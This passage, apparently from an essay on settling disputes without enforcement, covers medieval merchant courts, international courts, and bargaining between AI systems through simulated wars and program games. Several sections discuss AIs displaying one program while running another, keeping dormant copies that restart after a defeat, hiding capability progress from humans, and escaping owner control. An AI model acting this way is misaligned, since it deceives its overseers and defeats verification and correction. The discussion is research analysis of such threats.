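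In one of their examples, cheating earns 7, an inquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 wipes out what he gained over trading honestly and gives the victim 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, future trade is worth 6 to the cheat, so he pays the judgment. If δ were 0.8, future trade would be worth only 2.67, and he would refuse to pay.

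The rule about inquiries gives each merchant a private reason to make them, which benefits everyone. A merchant who skips the inquiry loses his right to complain, so his partner can cheat him safely. Without the rule, he might leave others to keep track of cheats. When the system works, nobody cheats, so the traders pay for inquiries but never for complaints or damages.

A corrupt judge could also threaten to report an honest trader as having an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. The trader can refuse if he expects that paying once will lead to further demands. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses his fee. In the example above, this requires δ to be at least 0.91, slightly more than honest trade alone requires. Milgrom and colleagues do not solve what they consider the hardest case, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the judge to conceal it.

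The history supports the model less than its medieval setting suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie show that the Champagne fairs had public courts throughout their rise. By the 1170s the counts had appointed special fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Merchants could also turn to town and church courts. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review of the model, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

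Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that the fairs jailed cheats caught there, and their argument mainly concerns merchants who had already left. Outside Champagne, the counts relied on exclusion. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The threatened ban resembles the punishment in the model, except that it came from a ruler and applied to a whole city's merchants.

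### From merchants to great powers

Two great powers with one vital dispute would meet few of the model's conditions. Inquiries would be easy, because every government would know if either power had defied the court. But for the same reason, the judge's records, the model's main contribution, would add little.

A merchant who refuses to pay a judgment loses a long series of trades, each about as valuable as the one he cheated on, but a great power has no comparable series of vital disputes. If continued access to the court is worth 0.1 of the prize to the loser, the threat of losing it can make the loser accept an award at most 0.1 of the prize worse than war. Judges at the fairs also had to keep their awards below the value of attending future fairs.

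Excluding a defiant state is also harder. In the model, traders lose nothing by shunning a merchant with an unpaid judgment, since they expect him to cheat them anyway. States that stopped trading with a great power would lose benefits that few could easily replace. Even if they excluded it from one institution, it might use another. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne in good standing, and they consider the model's omission of other trading centers a weakness.

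They also warn that fines may not work when a trader's wealth is mostly in land or other assets that are hard to transfer, because the loser then gives up much more than the winner receives. This is a serious problem for disputes over territory. A permanent court can meet the condition that the judge be honest more easily than a tribunal appointed for a single case, because the tribunal has no future business to lose.

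The model therefore suggests that courts that cannot use force can handle many modest disputes but few vital ones. Tumonis observes that states still rarely take disputes of major political importance to court, and that they excluded important disputes from arbitration under the Hague conventions. This fits the model, though states may avoid judges for other reasons. Many see a lawsuit as an unfriendly act, for example.

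### When power shifts after the ruling

An award that both sides at first prefer to war can become unacceptable later. Suppose a court gives A 0.6 of the prize when A's chance of winning a war is also 0.6. B gets 0.40 by obeying and expects 0.25 from fighting, so it obeys. If A's chance later falls to 0.3, B still gets 0.40 by obeying but now expects 0.55 from fighting. It will keep obeying only if the defiance cost is at least 0.15.

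The two sides could still avoid war by replacing the award, since both would now prefer any share for A between 0.15 and 0.45 to fighting. The greater danger is that A foresees its decline. Powell shows that fighting breaks out if

δM<sub>B</sub>(t + 1) − M<sub>B</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(t) + M<sub>B</sub>(t)].

M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> are what A and B can each secure by fighting at a given time, V is the total value of the prize from then on, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side measures how fast B is gaining power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the total A and B save by avoiding war.

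In the example, the surplus is 0.30. When A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of war to B rises by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.55. If both sides are very patient, a shift of this size is exactly at the threshold, and any larger shift leads to war.

Fearon's declining state faced the same problem without a court. Suppose again that the prize yields 1 a year and that both sides value each year's yield a tenth less than the previous year's, but that war costs each side 0.15 a year. If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 next year, A attacks now, because fighting now is worth 0.45 a year to A and waiting is worth at most 0.415. A court could not prevent the attack by awarding A everything, because next year B would refuse to honor the award.

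A slower shift is less dangerous. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.2 in equal steps over ten years, B could leave the original award in place for those ten years and reduce A's share to 0.35 afterward. This arrangement would be worth 0.51 a year to A, more than it expects from fighting now. B would never do better by attacking during the ten years.

An award can also shift power, as the earlier award of a mountain ridge did. Powell finds that states can transfer such land peacefully as long as no single transfer strengthens the recipient too much. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single transfer that raises the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points ensures war. A court could reduce this danger by leaving a mountain pass out of the award, or by requiring the winner to demilitarize it, though the winner would have to obey that requirement.

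A war that destroys the loser's army can settle a dispute for longer than a verdict can. In Powell's basic model, the winner eliminates its opponent and takes the whole prize, so later changes in economic or military strength don't matter. A lottery with the same odds gives the winner the prize but leaves the loser armed. To match the war, the lottery would also have to disarm the loser, who could refuse while still armed. If the loser of a war can rearm, the peace terms can become outdated just as a verdict can.

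Disarmament also saves the winner money. Suppose a court awards A 0.6 of the prize, but A must spend 0.2 every year on forces to deter B, leaving it with 0.4. A war that eliminated one side would give A a 60 percent chance of holding the whole prize without that expense. This chance is worth 0.45 after the cost of fighting, so A would rather fight. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, because it can arise even when the balance of power is stable.

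### Stronger courts and fewer settlements

Making defiance worse for the loser helps secure compliance once a court has ruled, but it also affects how states bargain beforehand. *Strengthening International Courts and the Early Settlement of Disputes* (Gilligan, Johns and Rosendorff, 2010) models courts with different degrees of jurisdiction and enforcement. In the model, stronger courts lead states to reveal less information in pretrial bargaining and make early settlement less likely. They also encourage brinkmanship over valuable assets, which leads to conflict if the court then refuses to intervene.

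A simpler example with invented numbers shows why settlement can become less likely. Suppose only A knows whether its legal case is strong (an 80 percent chance of winning) or weak (a 20 percent chance). Strong and weak cases are equally likely, and a trial costs each side 0.1. If the court's ruling has no effect, the sides divide the prize equally. A makes one demand, and B can accept it or go to court.

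If rulings take effect only a third of the time, a trial gives A an average share of 0.6 with a strong case and 0.4 with a weak one. A can then demand 0.7 or 0.5, the most B would concede to avoid a trial against a strong or a weak case. B must reject the higher demand half the time to stop a weak A from making it. If rulings always take effect, A can demand 0.9 or 0.3. A weak A then has more to gain by bluffing, so B must reject the higher demand three-quarters of the time. The share of disputes that go to trial rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, and average combined legal costs rise from 0.05 to 0.075.

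In this example, cheaper trials reduce total costs even though more disputes go to trial. If the stronger court's trials cost each side only 0.02, about 47 percent of disputes would reach trial, and average combined costs would fall to 0.019.

The saving is less certain if the court may decline to rule. Suppose that without a court, two states would fight over one dispute in ten, losing a combined 0.30 each time, and settle the rest. Their average loss per dispute would be 0.03. With a court whose trials lose them a combined 0.04, they might refuse to settle in 60 percent of disputes. If the court heard every case, their average loss would be 0.024. If it turned away one case in five and those disputes ended in war, the average loss would be 0.055. The court would then increase their average loss, even though they would still lose far less in each trial than in a war.

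Gilligan and colleagues conclude that reformers who strengthen international courts should also make international law more precise. In the trial example, if both sides could tell from the law whether A's case was strong, A could not bluff. B would have no reason to reject an honest demand, and the two would settle without a trial.

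## Simulated wars and binding lotteries between AI systems

A court that cannot use force relies on the loser having something to lose by defying it. Software agents might not need that incentive, because a designer can write a program that accepts the result. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies agents that separate designers have built to pursue different goals. In one example, one agent wants a white block on top of a black one, and another wants the reverse. No arrangement satisfies both, so they bargain over how to weight a coin, then toss it, and the winner moves the blocks. If they cannot agree on the weighting, the blocks stay where they are.

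Zlotkin and Rosenschein favor bargaining rules that maximize the product of the two agents' gains. If winning is worth u<sub>1</sub> to one agent and u<sub>2</sub> to the other, and the coin favors the first with probability q, the product is q(1 − q)u<sub>1</sub>u<sub>2</sub>. It is largest when q is one half, whatever the goals are worth, so the agents choose a fair coin. But an agent whose goal the blocks already satisfy refuses to toss, much as a state that holds disputed land might refuse to go to court.

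The coin is fair because neither agent can hurt the other if the talks fail. Between states, failed talks may lead to war. If both sides have the same costs, the product of their gains over war is (q − p + c − k)(p − q + c − k), which is largest when q equals p, so the same rule gives an equivalent lottery.

The agents can also cooperate before they toss a coin. Suppose two agents want the same block in different places, but both also want to reverse a stack of two other blocks. Each values its whole goal at 8 units of effort and would need 10 to achieve it alone, so neither would try. If they reverse the stack together, using 2 units each, the winner of the toss needs only 2 more to finish its goal. Winning is then worth 8 minus 2, or 6, so each agent's expected gain is half of 6, minus the 2 units already used, which is 1.

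Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build agents to keep their public commitments, and that someone can monitor and enforce those commitments if necessary. They also treat each negotiation as isolated, so a bad reputation would not hurt an agent in later ones. The agents need no sovereign of their own because their designers have already ensured that they will comply.

### Would two AIs accept a simulated war?

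Commenters on the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, on the online forum LessWrong, discussed AI systems that no such designers oversee. One argued that sufficiently rational agents would never fight, because they would agree on the likely result of a war and divide their resources accordingly. Another replied with Fearon's explanations for war, especially private information. The first then suggested that two AIs could commit to accepting the result of a simulated war, or of a real war confined to 1 percent of the universe.

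The other participant suspected that if agents know too little about each other to bargain, they may also know too little to agree on a procedure for exchanging information. The participant proposed testing this hunch by adding such a procedure to a standard bargaining model.

The hunch is right about agents that profit from their opponent's ignorance, such as the weak B that would refuse an accurate test. But it is wrong about agents that are merely optimistic, because two sides that each expect to win can both accept such a test, as in the earlier example of disagreement over the odds.

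A small real war would avoid arguments about the accuracy of a model, but each side's odds of winning might differ from those in a large war. An AI with a few excellent weapons could win the small war and lose the large one, so its opponent would refuse to settle the dispute with a small war.

### Simulating the war without changing the bargaining

Even an accurate simulation can hurt a side with bargaining power, as the earlier example of a strong or weak B showed. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this by changing how agents play so that none is worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), for people who delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play.

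In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of two parties who would by default fight over territory. The parties could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each party the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a similar arrangement in its research agenda, in which AIs bargain as they otherwise would but honor the outcome of a simulated war if bargaining fails.

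In the same example, A demands 0.9 of the prize, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses. If a refusal leads to a simulation that lowers each side's payoff by 0.02, instead of a war that lowers it by 0.1, a strong B gets 0.58 instead of 0.5. A gets 0.38 against a strong B instead of 0.3, which raises A's average from 0.75 to 0.77. A weak B still accepts 0.1, so nobody is worse off.

But a weak B would now like to refuse 0.1, because the simulation is worth 0.18 to it. A will agree to the simulation only if it can verify that a weak B will keep accepting 0.1, as if refusing still meant war. Each side must therefore promise to obey the result and to ignore the simulation when deciding what to demand.

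Breaking the second promise can make both sides worse off if the simulation is unreliable. In the Hawk/Dove dispute over the valley, each side insists one time in three, so they fight one time in nine, and each expects a payoff of 1/3. Suppose a free simulation with even odds replaces the war, but one time in five somebody rejects it and they fight anyway. Insisting against an insistent opponent is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while yielding is worth nothing, so both always insist. They then fight one time in five, and each expects 0.2. If both had kept insisting one time in three, they would have fought about one time in 45 and each expected 0.47.

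The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two ways to define the promise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its opponent had refused to take part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before choosing them. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known that its opponent would refuse. It meets the first definition but not the second. The agenda leaves open which definition opponents would insist on.

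### Keeping the threat while reducing the damage

Another method changes the payoffs so that the agents have no reason to change their behavior. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate it with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. The players write their moves on paper, and commit to act on what they have written in a way that gives these payoffs:

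| | Both dare | One dares and the other swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Paper game | −2, −2 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the paper game is half the original plus 2.5, so each player ranks its options as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six in both games, but the average payoff is 3.83 in the paper game, compared with 2.67 in the original. The extra value comes from a move that player 2 would never choose on its own, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. That move gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, and player 1 then compensates player 2. If both players write "dare," they randomize between actually crashing and both swerving, with a crash five times in twelve, which preserves the threat.

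Without that move, every outcome except the crash has a combined value of 6, so the players have nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider the right to a payment. If both players write "dare," they swerve but pay the outsider a total of 24, leaving each with the same −9 as in a crash. The outsider buys this right beforehand, and the players split the proceeds. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Neither player has a reason to dare more often, since daring still risks the same loss. Applied to war, the scheme would replace destruction with a payment, but someone would still have to collect it from two armed parties.

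The parties must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements larger and more common but tended to make choosing between them harder.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether agents would choose a safe Pareto improvement if each had its own beliefs about the others. They use program games, in which both players submit computer programs at the same time. Each program takes the other's code as input, and eventually returns an action and stops running. Each player submits the program it expects to do best given its beliefs about the other player, even if those beliefs are wrong.

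Conflict is still possible. In one of their examples, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, both get nothing. Each player may submit "always choose my favorite slot" because it thinks the other's program will probably yield to exactly that code. If both do this, they choose different slots and get nothing.

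To prevent such failures, a player can wrap its original program, called the default, inside a renegotiation program. The player also supplies a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome to one that is at least as good for both sides. Suppose A's default demands 0.7 of a prize, B's demands 0.5, and each fights if the other refuses. With A's chance of winning at 0.6, c at 0.15 and k at 0.02, A's renegotiation program runs as follows:

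1. Line 1 checks whether B has also submitted a renegotiation program.
2. If so, line 2 works out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here they would fight, which is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B.
3. Line 3 applies both sides' renegotiation functions to that outcome and checks whether the results match.
4. If they match, line 4 plays A's part in the new outcome. If both functions replace war with a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6, the values rise to 0.58 and 0.38.
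5. If they don't match, lines 5 and 6 play A's default action. A war follows if, for example, A's function names a lottery with odds of 0.7 and B's names one with odds of 0.5.
6. If B has not submitted a renegotiation program, lines 7 and 8 run A's default against B's program.

When both sides use the same function, renegotiation leaves neither player worse off, whatever their defaults. But a player may worry that willingness to renegotiate will provoke tougher opponents. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. This means that if B's program does not reach a renegotiated deal with A's, it must treat A's program exactly as it would have treated A's default. Under this assumption, each player expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program, and if players also prefer renegotiation when indifferent, all of them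 use it.

Even a small chance of punishment could outweigh the gain. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B will agree to the lottery, its expected gain is 0.026. But suppose some programs would have conceded 0.7 to A's default but fight any opponent willing to renegotiate. Meeting one would reduce A's payoff from 0.7 to 0.45, so a chance of just over 10 percent of meeting one would cancel the expected gain.

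### The guarantee and what it leaves out

Line 3 brings back the selection problem, because the two functions must return the same outcome. A more complex program therefore outputs a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. The players still have to agree on this rule, but their interests don't conflict over it, because each can adjust its set to get the same result whichever rule they use.

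In the meeting example, player 1 might accept the first slot and every outcome that is no better for either player. Player 2 might do the same with the second slot. The sets of outcomes they accept then overlap at the third slot, which is worth 1 to each, so they meet.

The general guarantee is called the Pareto meet minimum. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would help one player without hurting the other, and a player's guaranteed payoff is the lowest it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each player. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any set of programs that leaves a player with less than this, each player can extend its own program to guarantee these payoffs without expecting to do worse. Offering this minimum is safe because the opponent gets no more than it would by conceding completely.

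The proof again assumes that nobody punishes the extension. It also assumes that outcomes can vary continuously and that adding outcomes that are better for both sides to the overlap never makes either side worse off.

The guarantee is weaker than the lottery example suggests. If two sides can divide a prize in any proportion, giving everything to A is efficient, and so is giving everything to B. Each side's guaranteed payoff is therefore zero. In the war just described, they already expect 0.45 and 0.25, so the theorem does not imply that they will replace it with a lottery. The theorem would help in the valley, where war is worth −1 to each side, but it might raise their payoffs only to zero, which is what they would get if both left the valley empty. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players with conflicting interests may never do better than this guaranteed minimum, even with repeated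 renegotiation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges gaps in the theory. An agent could respond to a crude fact about its opponent, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, which would undermine the assumption about punishment. The Center's agenda also describes a flaw in the more elaborate program. The program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so the opponent has little to lose by demanding more. The Center proposes offering the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it, but says the formal details still need checking.

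### Disclosing a secret on conditions

Programs that can read each other's code could also reveal military strength, but an agent may still have good reason to keep a secret. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is about artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. It considers conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its secret only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. In its example, one agent discloses both its military strength and a secret technology after the other has committed not to exploit the technology and to settle the dispute by a lottery. The lottery avoids the losses of war and uses the odds of victory that the disclosure reveals.

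Suppose A has a secret weapon that gives it a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and would have a 40 percent chance without it. B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the weapon exists, so it puts A's chance of winning at 50 percent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 15 percent of the disputed prize by fighting, B will concede at most 65 percent of the prize and A will accept no less than 75 percent. Showing B the weapon could hurt A, because B might find a defense that reduced A's chance of winning to 50 percent.

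Now suppose B can commit to the lottery first. It expects 0.5 from the lottery and 0.35 from war, so it agrees. If A then reveals the weapon, A gets a 90 percent chance of the prize, which is better than the 0.75 it expected from war. B gets 0.1, rather than the −0.05 it would get from a war against the weapon. An A without the weapon can no longer claim that it is refusing the test to protect a secret, so B can treat a refusal as evidence that the weapon doesn't exist.

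Clifton also suggests that the agents could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the agents needed to reach a bargain, such as the 90 percent figure. B itself would never learn how the weapon worked, so A would depend less on B's promise not to exploit it.

According to Clifton, he and DiGiovanni showed in 2022 that agents capable of conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium. This answers the LessWrong objection in principle, but the agents may not choose that equilibrium. Disclosure may also be infeasible. The only way to find out how willing a complex civilization is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and its opponent might be unable to verify that the secrets it disclosed were real.

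### What could bind the loser

In a program game, the loser of a lottery gives up the prize because its program makes it do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealized setting, in which players can read each other's exact code and have already agreed to take part. An AI that controlled an army would need to show that the inspected program alone gave the army its orders. Otherwise, it would have no reason to concede after losing, like the country in Clifton's example that loses a lottery for a holy site.

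Verification is difficult because an AI can display one program and run another. A participant in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that any source code could be faked, and that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their values to each other. A computer run by a trusted third party could confirm which program was running on it, but could not rule out copies elsewhere, including dormant ones that would start after a defeat.

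Neither side needs to be certain that the other's program is genuine, however. Suppose A's own program would honor the lottery above, but B's might be a fake that would fight after losing. With p and q both at 0.6, A prefers the lottery to immediate war if it is at least 61 percent sure that B's program is genuine. If A's program is the one in doubt, B needs to be about 57 percent sure of it. A more destructive war would lower both thresholds.

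*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. Checking afterward is easier than inspecting an agent's code in advance, but it deters agents from breaking promises only if they lose something when caught.

A deposit could provide that loss. For example, both sides could place assets in a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically, and a side that defied the result would forfeit its assets. To match the losses from defiance calculated above, A would have to deposit at least 0.45 of the prize's value and B at least 0.25. The deposit would have to survive the war and stay out of reach of the side that forfeited it, which is easier to arrange for money than for territory or computing power.

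The most ambitious proposal is for the two AIs to build their own sovereign. One LessWrong participant outlined how they could agree on the design of a joint successor, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer all their resources to it and shut themselves down. The successor would pursue a combination of their goals, weighted to reflect what each could have gained by fighting. Clifton describes a similar successor whose only goal would be to follow the treaty. The loser could not defy the treaty because the successor would control everything the loser could have fought with.

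The transfer would be dangerous because each AI would want the other to disarm first. One participant in the thread objected that a simultaneous shutdown is vulnerable to cheating, and the participant who proposed the successor answered that an AI could devise a very secure process. Another objection was that each side would first need proof that a neutral arbiter would control all relevant resources, so they would need something close to a merged AI before they could start bargaining.

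### Commitments made too early

AIs might also bind themselves before they can inspect each other. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Because verification takes time, each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. They could have promised to back down if their demands proved incompatible, but an opponent that expected this would have demanded more.

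*The Commitment Races problem*, another LessWrong post, describes two AGIs that commit to punishing unfair demands but have different standards of fairness. One uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose one AI values a prize in proportion to its share, the other values a share at its square root, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives the first AI 67 percent of the prize, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 62 percent. Both AIs could be committed to war over the 5 percent difference.

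AI systems could replace a real war with a simulated one only if their commitments allowed it. Human developers might accidentally rule this out, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if no human could be reached, this rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. This is a goal the AI adds so that opponents will threaten it instead of what the AI really cares about. The center therefore plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements.

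Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase losses from conflict, because agents might then threaten each other more often. AIs may also be able to start wars before they can build transparent successors. Even once they can, an AI that stops to build one might fall behind its rivals.

### Choosing a simulator

Two AIs that agree to simulate a war must still choose a model of it. Suppose one reasonable model gives A a 70 percent chance of winning and another gives it 50 percent. In the dispute above, both sides would accept any chance for A between 47 and 73 percent instead of fighting, so both would prefer either model to war. But A will insist on the first model and B on the second, which creates a new Hawk/Dove dispute. They could toss a coin to choose a model or average the two, but each side would then have a reason to propose a more extreme model at the start.

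Two AI systems, A and B, can run a simulated war thousands of times to estimate A's chance of winning, then divide the prize in that proportion. If the estimate is 0.6, A gets 60% of the prize, and neither side would gain by fighting over the division, even without a sovereign, deposit or inspected code. This is more useful than running the simulation once and giving the winner everything, which requires the loser to accept a total loss, provided that the prize is divisible and dividing it does not change the balance of power.

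### AI agents whose owners can be sued

Most AI agents today have owners whom a court can compel to pay. For deals between agents of different organizations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends contracts that name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable commitments. It warns that this kind of review works only at human speed. It also recommends keeping records of agents' past conduct, but as with any system based on reputation, an agent can escape its record if it can return under a new identity.

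Some researchers propose automating part of adjudication. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a disputed outcome triggers a review of the agents' logs. Cryptographic proofs show whether anyone has altered the logs. A program on a shared ledger then checks the decision and carries out the penalty, which may include restricting an agent's access to later tasks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) keeps humans as judges. In its illustrative case, a three-member panel has 72 hours to decide whether an AI agent was right to block a payment of €340,000.

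Agents have advertised similar services themselves. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a post promoting an escrow protocol meant to protect agents from paying for services they never receive. The post calls the protocol a complete legal system, but this sales claim isn't evidence that the protocol works.

An arbiter has the most power when agents cannot act without its approval, since the losing agent then has no way to defy a ruling. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) tests such an arbiter in a mobile network, where one agent seeks capacity for its users and another tries to save resources by reducing total capacity. After the first agent's allocation had settled into a pattern, it still swung by 10.4 units without the arbiter, compared with 1.4 units with it. In five runs, the arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because they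 would have exceeded the available capacity.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure for language-model agents that share a power grid. Here too, the agents act within a system that somebody else operates. No agent in any of these designs can seize the resource and stop the operator from taking it back.

### Disputes with an AI that no state can compel

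An AI that had escaped its owner's control, or had become too powerful to shut down safely, would be in a different position. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to this case and argues that both of Fearon's main causes of war, private information and commitment problems, would be especially likely between humans and AGIs.

States can estimate each other's strength by counting tanks and studying past wars. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are much harder to measure, that humans cannot easily interpret how AI systems work, and that the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A simulated war would require the measurements that are missing. Humans would also have little reason to trust a simulator built by the AI, and might be unable to build an adequate one themselves.

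Goldstein also worries that an AI's power could grow quickly and in sudden jumps. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of winning a war in which each side would suffer losses worth 0.15 of what is at stake. The AI will obey any award that gives it at least 0.05 of the stakes, and humans will obey any award that gives the AI at most 0.35. If an upgrade raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, these limits become 0.45 and 0.75. No single award satisfies both sides before and after the upgrade. If humans foresee the jump and care enough about the future, they will do better by attacking first. An AI that expects this has a reason to hide its progress.

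Two upgrades of 20 percentage points each would be less dangerous. After the first, the acceptable awards would range from 0.25 to 0.55. This overlaps with both the range before it and the range after the second upgrade, so the two sides could adjust the terms gradually. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities improve and finding better ways to measure them. Limits would help only if humans could verify that the AI was not secretly exceeding them.

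Humans and AIs would also lack the established focal points that states have, such as old borders and conventions about possession. Nobody has settled what an AI may keep or which of its actions would justify a war. Goldstein suggests that designing AIs to resemble humans could help.

A court could supply some of the missing rules, but its judges would probably be human and so belong to one of the parties. An AI judge might have learned its standards from the human side, or share a design with the AI in the dispute. As long as humans could shut the AI down, they could enforce a ruling against it, but it could not enforce one against them in any comparable way. If the AI later became the stronger side, the problem would be reversed.

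Goldstein also proposes letting AI systems participate in democratic institutions, which would give them a stake in the body that makes and enforces the rules. This comes closest to giving both sides a common sovereign. But an AI that was growing stronger would have to keep accepting votes and verdicts after it became able to overturn them. Humans would also have to share power with the AI before knowing whether it would keep accepting them.

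## Experiments with people and with language models

Two sides should accept a lottery with roughly the same odds as war if somebody can enforce the result, and refuse it if nobody can. Economists have tested both predictions on students competing for small sums of money. An experimenter can choose whether to enforce the result, which is impossible with states.

### Trading a fight for a coin toss

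Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, had pairs of players compete for a prize of 100 francs, worth $4. To fight for it, each player spends up to 100 francs and loses that money whether or not it wins. Spending more improves a player's chances, and each franc counts for more if the player is stronger. If the players' strengths are a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> and they spend e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, player 1 wins with probability

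a<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub>/(a<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub>).

Before fighting, both players can agree to toss a fair coin for the prize. The computer then pays the winner, and the loser cannot object.

The players choose how much to spend on this war. In equilibrium each spends 100p(1 − p), where p is the stronger player's chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 100p² to the stronger player and the coin flip is worth 50, so the stronger player should accept the coin flip only if p is below about 71 percent. The weaker player should always accept it.

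The experiment involved 180 students at a private American university. Each pair played 15 rounds, then everyone switched roles and partners and played another 15. Only some sessions offered the coin.

| | Near-equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's predicted chance of winning | 60% | 80% |
| Predicted value of fighting (stronger, weaker) | 36, 16 | 64, 4 |
| Predicted rate of fighting when the coin was available | 0% | 100% |
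| Observed rate of fighting when the coin was available | 40% | 63% |
| Stronger player refused the coin | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker player refused the coin | 13% | 6% |
| Pair's average combined payoff without the coin | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Pair's average combined payoff with the coin available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

The theory predicts that near-equal players never fight and unequal players always do. Unequal players did fight more often, and it was usually the stronger player who refused the coin flip. But near-equal players still fought in two rounds out of five, and unequal players settled more than a third of their disputes.

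Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that either a dislike of unequal outcomes or spite explains both results, because the first would reduce fighting in both groups and the second would increase it in both. They suggest instead that players made mistakes, which could only raise the rate of fighting where the prediction was zero and lower it where the prediction was 100 percent. In either group, a mistake would lose the stronger player only 14 francs on average, or about 7 cents per round, since the experimenters paid out only 4 of the 30 rounds.

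Fighting was also less profitable than the theory assumes. In sessions without the coin, players spent more than predicted, so the stronger of two unequal players earned 55.2 francs per round instead of 64, not much more than the 50 the coin was worth. This can explain only part of the unexpected peace, because stronger players who fought in sessions with the coin earned 61.7. Stronger players also refused the coin more often as the rounds went on, so some of the peace between unequal players may have come from inexperience.

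A weighted coin might have done better, because with the predicted payoffs, both players in an unequal pair would gain from any coin that gave the stronger one a 64 to 96 percent chance of winning. Kimbrough and colleagues left that test for later research.

### When the loser can still fight

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) removes enforcement from the coin toss. Two equally strong players can toss a coin for a prize, but if either rejects the result, they fight for the prize as if they had never tossed. In theory, each player spends 25 francs on the fight and gains an average of 25 francs after that expense. A player who loses the toss and accepts the result gets nothing, so in theory the loser always fights, and neither player will pay to toss the coin.

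The 198 students each played 30 rounds with the same partner, in one of three versions. In one, the computer tossed the coin in every round. In another, both players had to agree to the toss, which was free. In the last, both had to agree and each then paid 5 francs. These are the averages for rounds 5 to 29:

| | Toss imposed | Toss chosen, free | Toss chosen, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44 | 62 | 92 |
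| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Loser obeyed after a toss | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled by the coin | 54% | 41% | 20% |
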